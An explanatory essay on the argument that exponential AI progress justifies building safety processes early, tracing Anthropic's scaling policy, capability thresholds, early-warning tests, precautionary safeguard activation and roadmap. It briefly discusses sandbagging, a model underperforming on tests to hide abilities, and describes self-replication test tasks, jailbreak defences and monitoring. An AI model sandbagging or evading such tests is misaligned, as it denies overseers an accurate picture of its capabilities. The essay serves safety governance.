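# Building AI safety processes before they are needed: the argument from exponential growth

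## The argument, its premises and where it came from

Leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test their models for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into essential computer networks. They began much of this work before any model clearly had these abilities. A common argument for starting early is that AI improves exponentially, so a company that waits until a danger is obvious will have too little time to organise a response. Anthropic has documented this reasoning at length, and most of the argument's history involves the company.

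What the argument tells developers to build is a safety process: a repeatable organisational routine, with staff and authority behind it, for testing, reviewing, monitoring or stopping AI work. A team that examines every new model for help with weapons, and can hold back a release, is running one. A safeguard is narrower. It is a specific protection, such as a filter on a model's outputs or a control on access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). In steps, the argument goes like this:

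1. AI capabilities grow exponentially.
2. Dangerous abilities arrive along with the useful ones, at dates nobody can predict exactly.
3. Safety processes take a long time to build.
4. Being late with them costs far more than being early.
5. Developers should therefore build safety processes before they need them.

### What grows exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore constant. A quantity that starts at x₀ and has a doubling time d reaches x₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4 after one year, 64 after three years and 1,024 after five. Someone who saw only the first year's gain of 3 and expected the same gain every year would forecast 16 for year five. After three years the quantity is still at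 only about 6 per cent of its five-year level, which is why the early part of the curve looks unalarming.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy, applies this to the computation used to train the largest AI models. Some of the company's founders had found in the 2010s that this computation was growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. *Core views on AI safety* argues that people are bad at recognising exponential growth in its early phases, when they treat a burst of progress as an exception and expect things to return to normal.

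The first premise is about abilities, though, and computation is only an input. A scaling law links the two. It is a regular relation between the resources that go into a model and the model's average error in predicting text or other data. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this relation as a power law, meaning that each time computation is multiplied by a given factor, the error falls by a fixed proportion, provided there is enough data and the model is large enough. Exponential growth in computation therefore produces a steady decline in error. Whether ability grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. Exam scores cannot grow exponentially for long because they stop at 100 per cent, but there is no such limit on the length of task a model can finish, and growth on that measure has been fast. The *International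 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published before December 2025, found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

The premise also extends a past trend into the future. Bengio and colleagues think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 essay that its whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded". It thought the picture more likely right than wrong, but acknowledged that its own work on AI might bias it, and relied on the weaker claim that the picture was too plausible to dismiss with confidence. That is probably enough for the argument, which needs only a serious chance of continued exponential growth,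 provided the other premises hold.

### Dangerous abilities without a date

The second premise goes back to the same paper by Ganguli and colleagues, all then at Anthropic, who argued that the general trend in large models is predictable but the particulars are not. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. In their clearest example, every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time. They worried that a harmful skill could appear in the same way, without any sign of it in smaller models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) says that a laboratory training a larger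 model is therefore "buying a mystery box" and can predict little about what preparations it will need.

Some of this abruptness may come from how researchers measure performance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that certain "emergent" abilities look more gradual and predictable under continuous measures. For example, if a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it completes the task about 82 per cent of the time. This improvement would look much more sudden to researchers who scored only completed tasks than to those who scored each step. Better measurement could therefore restore some predictability, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

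A separate difficulty is that a model accepts almost any input, so its developers may not know about an ability until someone happens to ask for it. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right prompts could get the model to discuss any topic. A dangerous ability can likewise exist for some time before anyone knows about it, leaving developers less time to prepare.

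### Slow to build, costly to lack

Support for the third premise comes mostly from developers' accounts of their own work. When Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it expected the next tier of protections to become binding within a year or two and to need "substantial effort, investment, and planning". Some of the required protections did not yet exist in any form, and the policy warned that meeting higher tiers might take research breakthroughs. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's co-founders, one compares the task with car safety, whose institutions developed over many years, and doubts that AI developers have that long. Another argues for starting with an imperfect process because the first attempt will be wrong, a company needs three or four passes, and it is better to make the early mistakes while the stakes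 are low.

The fourth premise is that a testing team that has nothing to find for two years costs little compared with the possible loss. The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerned catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Building a safety process now instead of later is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C. Here C is the extra cost of building it now, L is the loss if the danger arrives and no process is in place, and p is the chance that the danger arrives before a process begun later could be ready. A process built early may fit the danger badly, so q is the share of the loss that it would prevent. If L is a thousand times C, the expected saving is ten times the extra cost even when p and q are both only 10 per cent.

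High stakes therefore justify acting despite a lot of doubt, but not unlimited doubt. If a process addresses the wrong danger, q is close to zero. It can even be negative if a useless routine persuades people that they are safe. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Premise 4 is that waiting too long is much worse than acting too early.

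If dangers came at unpredictable dates and processes took years to build, there would be a case for starting early even under slow, steady progress. Exponential growth adds to that case by raising p, because it shortens the time between the first sign of an ability and its full arrival.

### From a single cap to a series of thresholds

The argument took its practical form in late 2022, in talks between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. According to the co-founders' conversation, they first considered a cap, under which developers would stop enlarging their models at some point until they had solved certain safety problems. A single cap that would later be lifted came to seem odd to them, so they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stricter protections as a developer passed more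 of them. Christiano set out to design the scheme because they thought other companies would be less likely to adopt a rule from a competitor.

Anthropic's *Core views* essay, of March 2023, already announced the plan. The company would make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met. The essay was frank about how little anyone could foresee, and on research it took the line that planning is indispensable while plans are useless. (This fits the case for safety processes rather well, since a team that knows how to run tests keeps its value when the particular tests go out of date.)

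Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September 2023. It credited Christiano and ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's model-testing team, which later became the independent organisation METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but none yet reliable enough to matter. A model would belong at ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

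That boundary is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. An if-then commitment is a promise that named safeguards will be in place if a model reaches the threshold. For ASL-3, these included security strong enough that anyone short of a state would be unlikely to steal the weights, and release only after expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Regular tests were meant to trigger somewhat below the threshold, giving the company advance warning. The company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It admitted that the scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it", and left ASL-4 undefined.

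A week later ARC Evals (now METR) published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The stated aim was to keep protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. A good policy had to specify the observations that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, the protections needed, the tests for dangerous capabilities, the response if protections fell behind (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to verify that the developer was keeping its commitments.

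Amodei presented the argument to governments on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), he said that available computation was growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months. The general trend of improvement was predictable, he said, but the moment when AI would acquire a specific skill, including a dangerous one, was very hard to predict. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously developing a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. He also said that the policy had taken up 10 to 20 per cent of his own time for three months and half of a co-founder's, and that several teams had sharply increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures before the first ASL-3 model.

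Other developers followed with their own published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which set capability thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

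The rationale has changed less than the policy. In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0, a rewrite that loosened some of the earlier promises. It described the policy as an attempt to address risks that did not exist when the policy was written but could emerge rapidly from "an exponentially advancing technology". The company noted that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023 and had since become able to browse the web, run code and carry out long sequences of actions.

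### Three claims that travel together

"Act early" can mean at least three things, and the argument supports some of them better than others. Preparing early means hiring staff, writing tests and building safeguards so they are ready when needed. Imposing safeguards early means switching them on before anyone has shown that a model requires them, which immediately inconveniences legitimate users because filters also block innocent requests. Legislating early means binding every developer by law, including those who disagree.

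Only the claim about preparing follows directly from the five steps, because a long build time is no reason to switch on a safeguard that already exists. Imposing a safeguard early requires a further premise, that tests cannot show in time whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under an if-then commitment, the developer prepares safeguards now and imposes them later, based on evidence. METR hoped in 2023 that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, provided the tests were accurate enough. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that some of its models had come close to thresholds, that it could not establish whether they had crossed them, and that it had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

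The case for legislating early needs further premises, such as that some developers will not prepare unless the law makes them, or that legislatures are even slower to build things than companies are. METR did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, and Amodei called them a prototype for it. The laws that have since appeared stay close to the claim about preparing. California's Senate Bill 53, in the wording that METR reproduces, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached. This comes close to writing "build before need" into regulatory guidance, but it does not require any particular safeguard before the danger arises.

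### Where people part ways

There are three main views on what to do. The first, which is the conclusion of the argument, is to build safety processes early. The second is to wait for clearer evidence, because its supporters think nobody can design a good process for a danger they do not yet understand. The third is for developers to slow down as well as prepare, because its supporters doubt that preparation can keep up with the present pace of development. This complaint is nearly as old as responsible scaling policies themselves. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online discussion, quotes James Payor's objection that the name implies there is "no reason to just stop", although Payor otherwise liked the content.

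Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact, which correspond to p and q. The first is whether, under exponential growth, the warning time (from the first recognised sign of a dangerous capability to its arrival) is longer than the build time of the process meant to handle it. If warnings come years ahead, waiting carries little risk, but if they come weeks ahead, even a process started early may fail unless AI development slows. The second is how well the processes that developers built early worked when they were needed.

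## How developers put the argument to work inside the company

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a testing schedule based on expected growth. Developers have since begun making safeguards a condition of launch and switching them on while the evidence is still unclear, and Anthropic also publishes safety goals with dates. Nearly all the information about these routines comes from the companies themselves. Anyone can compare their dated policies and announcements, but outsiders have had few chances to check the test results and staffing figures behind them.

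### Tests that trip early

If a developer tests only for a dangerous ability, a positive result means that it has already trained the dangerous model. Nick Joseph, then Anthropic's head of training, described how the company gets an earlier warning in a May 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Anthropic defines "red-line" capabilities, which no model should acquire until protections are ready. It then writes easier tests, which Joseph compared to yellow lines. A model that passes them may not be dangerous, but it needs a closer look.

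The yellow-line tasks that tested whether a model might copy itself and spread included adding a security hole to a popular open-source program, stealing an access key from Anthropic's service or a mock-up of it, and making a worm that could infect undefended machines. A model that managed all of these would have many of the skills needed to survive on its own. For biological weapons, staff began with multiple-choice questions, reasoning that a model that did poorly on them could probably not help much. They also ran trials in which some people worked on relevant tasks with Claude and others with a search engine.

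Staff run these tests on versions of the model that have not learned to refuse harmful requests. Someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, so the tests need to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

In 2023 Anthropic used effective compute to set how often it would test its models and how far below the capability threshold a test should trigger. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have taken to train if training methods had never improved, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of the method counts as a fourfold increase. The company would test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model that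 only just triggered the test would need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

Testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute gives a warning before a model crosses a threshold set at six times the warning level. Suppose the warning level is T and the threshold is 6T. In the worst case, staff test a model just below T, get no warning, and test again just below 4T. The second test gives a warning, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before the model crosses the threshold. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, a model could go from below the warning level to beyond the threshold between tests.

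Because the interval between tests is set as a multiple, the tests come sooner when growth speeds up. Faster growth also shortens the buffer in months, but the safeguards take just as long to build.

The 2023 policy also set out what staff would do if a model triggered a test. If the next level's protections for the weights were ready, staff would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, they would pause training and investigate. If they found that the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one and revise the policy. If the model was close to the threshold, they would keep training paused until the protections were in place. If it had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

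Joseph said that Anthropic first ran the tests on Claude 3, partway through training, and that all of the training team's plans depended on the results. Some of the company's best researchers had to work on the tests, because a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability could miss it.

The sixfold buffer lasted 13 months. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short of its own policy. Its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. In one area of danger, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because no available technique could predict one with confidence. They had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

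The missing buffer is the most important of them, because the scheme depended on knowing how far away the threshold was. The revised policy replaced the fixed multiple with informal estimates of how further growth would affect a model's abilities. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval to six months, because quarterly deadlines had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

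By July 2026 Anthropic had moved further from fixed numbers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and calls instead for a reasoned argument about risk. It now publishes a Risk Report covering its models every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic has kept the principle of looking for danger before it arrives through all these revisions, but the policy no longer specifies a margin.

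In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly attaches an "alert threshold" to its early-warning tests, meant to flag that a model may reach one of the framework's critical capability levels before the next round of testing.

### A deadline that is a capability

At Bletchley Park in 2023, Amodei advised governments and other developers to write safety protocols into product and research requirements. He wanted staff to expect that missing a safety deadline would directly affect the company's ability to keep training models and ship products on time. Anthropic later called this an "internal forcing function" because the policy was meant to make a growing organisation treat safeguards as launch requirements.

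Joseph said that the rule had put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because an unfinished safeguard could hold up revenue. He liked that it rewarded results and that a team could not satisfy it by spending a certain amount of money or showing effort.

The safety teams' deadline depended on when Joseph's own team produced a model with a certain capability. Someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when AI Safety Level 3, the next tier of protections, would become necessary. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked the same question, Joseph said he was not sure and that opinions varied a lot. The argument's second premise, that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, had become a practical problem for the safety teams. Anthropic switched on the Level 3 protections just under a year after the interview.

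Under the 2023 policy, a designated officer would report to the board every quarter on how the work was going, including any deficiencies. The company would arrange its finances so it could afford to pause training. Staff would test their procedures for pausing a training run and restricting access to a model. Amodei confirmed in November 2023 that the officer was in the role.

Joseph said that 8 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security, which included protecting the company's computers and trade secrets as well as the model weights. He thought that running the tests took little computation and that the main demand was on people's time, with whole teams writing tests and developing safeguards. Amodei described the time he had personally spent on the policy as a signal to employees that the leadership was serious.

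A year after Joseph's interview, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) put the share of staff in security and related roles at 5.2 per cent. In its standard, the company anticipated needing 5 to 10 per cent. The two figures may not count the same jobs, and a smaller share of a larger company can still be more people. Even so, they don't indicate that the share rose as the threshold approached, and the later figure is barely within the anticipated range.

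Making safeguards a launch requirement gives a company a reason to finish them, but also a reason to decide that they are already good enough or that the model is not so dangerous after all. Wiblin pointed out that the policy relied on words such as "unlikely" and "substantially", and that staff had discretion over how hard to look for dangerous abilities. Joseph accepted that much depended on good faith. Anthropic had a team to check that others had run the tests properly. Joseph said he would be more comfortable with outside auditors, but he did not think any yet had the necessary expertise and standing.

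Anthropic changed its Level 3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Originally, the only insiders the standard excluded from the threats it had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 the company widened this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and later that month it declared the standard met. It explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people getting access to an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft by one of a small number of employees. This may well be correct, but the published documents don't show whether the threat analysis alone led to the change or whether the approaching launch played a part.

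In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the forcing function had worked and had led it to develop stronger safeguards. The dated documents give this some support. In October 2024, the company published a plan for Level 3 with four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and rapid fixes after a successful jailbreak. The system it launched seven months later included all four, 20 months after the first policy had committed it to Level 3. The record does not show what Anthropic would have built without the policy, but work on the safeguards began well before the model that prompted their use.

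### Switching on Level 3 before the answer was in

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under Level 3 protections without having established that the model needed them. This is the best-documented example of precautionary activation. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

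By then the burden of proof had moved. The 2023 policy started the process when a model tripped a test, whereas the October 2024 revision required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. When Anthropic announced that it was activating the stronger standard, it explained that it had to apply the standard to any model that had reached the threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

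Anthropic judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold to release under Level 2. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for parts of biological weapons work, and the company expected its successors to come close to the threshold. So after the launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not tests had shown a need for them by then.

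The results for Claude Opus 4 made the decision look sensible. The model was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic could also rule out the need for Level 4.

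When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still evaluating the model and could not say whether it had crossed the Level 3 threshold. Testing for dangerous abilities is difficult, and the company said it takes longer to get an answer as a model approaches the threshold.

Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted to be able to apply the protections before they were required, and because it expected them to need repeated revision and wanted to get started. Only the second reason explains why the company switched the safeguards on. It could have been ready without switching them on, but some faults appear only in use, when legitimate customers run into the filters and attackers look for ways around them.

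Wiblin had suggested something similar to Joseph a year earlier, asking whether developers should practise using advanced safeguards before they needed them. Joseph was wary. He said that applying so much caution to harmless models would forfeit their benefits and make people think the company was crazy. The protections Anthropic eventually chose were narrow enough to avoid most of these problems. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and tests before release suggested they would add only a moderate amount of computation.

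Anthropic aimed its measures against misuse mainly at universal jailbreaks. Biosecurity specialists had told the company that an AI model would be most useful to a weapon-maker over a long project with many rounds of questions, so it concentrated on denying sustained help rather than blocking every individual fact. Its main tool was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that check the user's input and Claude's output and cut off the response if it contains prohibited material. To train them, staff described which uses were prohibited, borderline or plainly acceptable, then generated artificial examples of each.

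Other measures supported the classifiers. A slower but more accurate system reviewed conversations afterwards, too late to stop them. Researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and Anthropic planned to strengthen its classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Staff computers would run only approved software. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This slows theft because the weights of a large model are an enormous file. At one megabyte a second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte, which gives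 the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary.

Anthropic introduced the protections as a precaution while it completed its tests, and said it might remove them if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 they were still in place, and the company was still unsure whether its models had reached the threshold. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

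The published record contains much more detail about the safeguards than about the danger. Anthropic withheld its specific threat scenarios to avoid helping would-be attackers. The judgement that Claude Opus 4 was close to the threshold rests on the company's own tests and those of specialists it engaged.

OpenAI has made the same kind of decision in two areas. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but had chosen to be cautious. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Each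 designation activated the corresponding safeguards.

These cases point to a weakness in if-then commitments, because tests have tended to be inconclusive near the threshold. The companies' reports suggest that they took the cautious option when in doubt, at least where suitable safeguards were ready and affordable. They had that option because they had prepared early.

A similar difficulty has arisen with AI that could take over AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for this ability, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. This was also a precaution, although in this case the company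 supplied a written analysis early, which its policy would otherwise have required only after a model crossed the threshold.

### Goals with dates

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. The company says it will openly grade its progress toward these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It also says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. The roadmap is again meant to force action, this time on projects that need several departments to cooperate and may conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

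The Roadmap's dated goals depend on a guess about when the danger will come. Anthropic thinks it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. This is probably the most direct use of the argument from growth in any developer's planning, because a forecast of AI capability sets the timetable for safety work.

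The table lists the main goals as of the 19 October 2026 update, which was still the latest in late November. Anthropic assigned the grades itself.

| Goal | Target date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an update of 8 July |
| Two experimental "moonshot" security projects | September 2026, after a delay to one of them | "Broadly achieved" |
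| Systematic checks that Claude is trained and behaves in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and principles it wants Claude to have | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October |
| Internal attack-testing that outperforms the public reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
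| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development work, with AI monitoring | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | 15 January 2027 | Added in October |
| Broad improvement of company security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

The completed attack-testing goal has the clearest evidence. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the people who had tried to defeat its biological weapons filters for rewards between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human participants took weeks or months. Anthropic had originally promised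 to outperform the collective contributions of hundreds of participants, a somewhat different test from beating the best single entry on each question, but the company judged that the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate too. It had yet to publish a full account.

The security projects went less smoothly. One was to build a mock research environment under extreme security, possibly cut off from outside networks. Days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. The company said at the time that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not given the same attention to physical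 security. The other project produced a working check that a model's outputs come from the expected weights.

This is useful evidence for the argument that developers should start before they know exactly what they need. Anthropic began with doubts about isolation, tried it on a small scale and came away with definite plans. But it also shows a problem with dated goals, because the company postponed the work by four and a half months for something it considered more urgent. That may have been the right priority, but an outsider can't tell whether a goal was delayed for that reason or because it proved too difficult.

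Anthropic retired the goal about Claude's constitution 18 days after its deadline. The company had kept the document up to date and added checks against it to its assessments of new models. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It had also tried a special review of its training data, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. Anthropic explained all of this openly, as it had promised, but nobody will now grade the unfinished part in public. In March, it completed an internal report on the retention of users' data. It then decided against setting another dated goal, reasoning that other internal processes would supply enough pressure.

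This self-assessment is subject to some checks. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company has missed. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the Roadmap without the public version's redactions. The Trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to examine whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made anything safer.

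In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, cautiously welcomed the new approach. GovAI hopes that other developers will also adopt roadmaps and risk reports, but warns that they may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting enough in their place. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow in practice.

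Even softer commitments need deadlines that fit the forecast behind them, and not all of the Roadmap's do. Most of the remaining goals are due by mid-January 2027, about when Anthropic thinks automated research could begin. But the broad security improvements, meant to protect the company against theft of its model weights and interference with its training, are not due until July.

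## The case for building early

People who favour building early think that safety work is likely to finish late, as Anthropic's security improvements may, and that finishing late is much worse than starting early. Some of their reasons come from developers' experience of running safety processes, and others from psychology and economics.

### Making the mistakes while they are cheap

In a recorded conversation from December 2024, Anthropic's co-founders discussed why their Responsible Scaling Policy had needed so much revision. One said that setting the thresholds and tests had been much harder than expected, because such a new technology has a wide grey area between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. Another replied that nobody can predict the grey areas before trying to implement the whole policy. The company was therefore trying to do that as soon as it could, to find out what would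 go wrong. This is why one co-founder said "you want to get your iterations in early" when the stakes are rising.

Several of the problems they described had little to do with how dangerous the models were. The company had reorganised the people who ran the policy to clarify who was responsible for what. It had rewritten the text because the old version sounded technocratic and a little adversarial, and employees needed to understand it well enough to notice when something was wrong. One co-founder thought that most failures would come from miscommunication inside the organisation, and wanted every employee to be like a factory worker who can spot that a seatbelt doesn't connect properly and tell someone in charge. A company can find and correct such faults while its models are still harmless.

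The co-founders also valued the practice itself. One said the details of the policy might change a lot, but "building the muscle of just doing it" was the really valuable part. Joseph used the same metaphor when he told 80,000 Hours about the security work and harmlessness training that Anthropic was applying in 2024 to models it considered incapable of causing a catastrophe.

Exponential growth makes this argument stronger than it would be under steady progress. Suppose a team needs four passes, six months apart, to get a safety process right, and the harm a mistake can do is proportional to the model's ability, which doubles every six months. If a mistake in the first pass can do 1 unit of harm, one mistake in each pass can do 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units in total. If the team starts two years later, the same mistakes can do 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 240 units, sixteen times as much, and the team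 has no process in the meantime. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio depends only on the length of the delay and the doubling time.

Anthropic's history supports part of the argument. Its early lapses in testing came while it still judged the risk to be minimal, so it could correct them with little harm. But even with practice, it did not find a reliable way to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Trying a design early shows sooner whether it works, but if it doesn't, someone still has to come up with a better one.

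Early passes can also miss problems that only more capable models will cause. Rob Wiblin asked Joseph what would happen if a model performed badly on a test to hide what it could do, which researchers call sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and fail, so that staff would know to stop before training one that could succeed. He admitted this was not certain, particularly if abilities jumped suddenly. So the iteration argument is probably stronger for reporting lines, staffing and the routine of testing than for tests of abilities no model yet has.

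### What lateness costs

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a group of 25 researchers argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). The statement first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They wrote that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warned that decades could be too long for AI. They did not put a figure on either cost, which leaves open what sort of figures the claim needs.

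The inequality that introduced the argument can show this. Let f, the share of the early work that still fits the danger when it arrives, take the place of q. Building early then pays when

p × f × L > C

As before, p is the chance that a later start would be too late, L is the loss at stake, and C is the extra cost of starting early.

Suppose p = 0.05, L = 100 and C = 1. If f = 0.3, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5, which is more than the cost, so the company should build. If f = 0.1, the expected saving is only 0.5, so the company should wait. The break-even point is f = 0.2. Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how severe the danger is but disagree on whether to build early, because one expects 30% of the early work to survive and the other expects 10%.

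In both versions of the example, there is a 95 per cent chance that starting late would have been fine. A company that follows the inequality will therefore often seem to have prepared unnecessarily, just as most people who insure their houses never have a fire. Preparations that turn out not to be needed are weak evidence against the policy, unless there are enough of them to suggest that p is much smaller than everyone thought.

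C is easy to overstate. If a company will need a testing team in two years anyway, hiring one now adds only two years of salaries and some work that the team will have to redo. The company would pay the later salaries in either case. But C isn't always small. Bengio and colleagues also called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. If the extra cost in the example were 10 instead of 1, building early would not be worthwhile even with a perfect fit, because the expected saving could not exceed 5. Spending on that scale would be justified only with a higher p or a much larger L. The statement describes a very large L, since it includes human extinction among the possible outcomes. Less extreme assumptions are enough to justify a testing team or a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing a model.

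If-then commitments also make an early start less expensive, because developers can delay the most expensive measures until there is evidence that they are needed. The statement recommends laws that work in a similar way, with requirements that would relax if progress slowed. Developers would also have to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. This is easier for a system that can't do much, so the burden would fall mainly on developers of the most capable systems. Joseph said something similar about Anthropic's policy. If he expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten, the company would not put its most expensive measures in place until it needed them. Its early spending would go toward preparation, which would cost much less than running every safeguard for eight years before it was needed.

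### How badly people judge exponential growth

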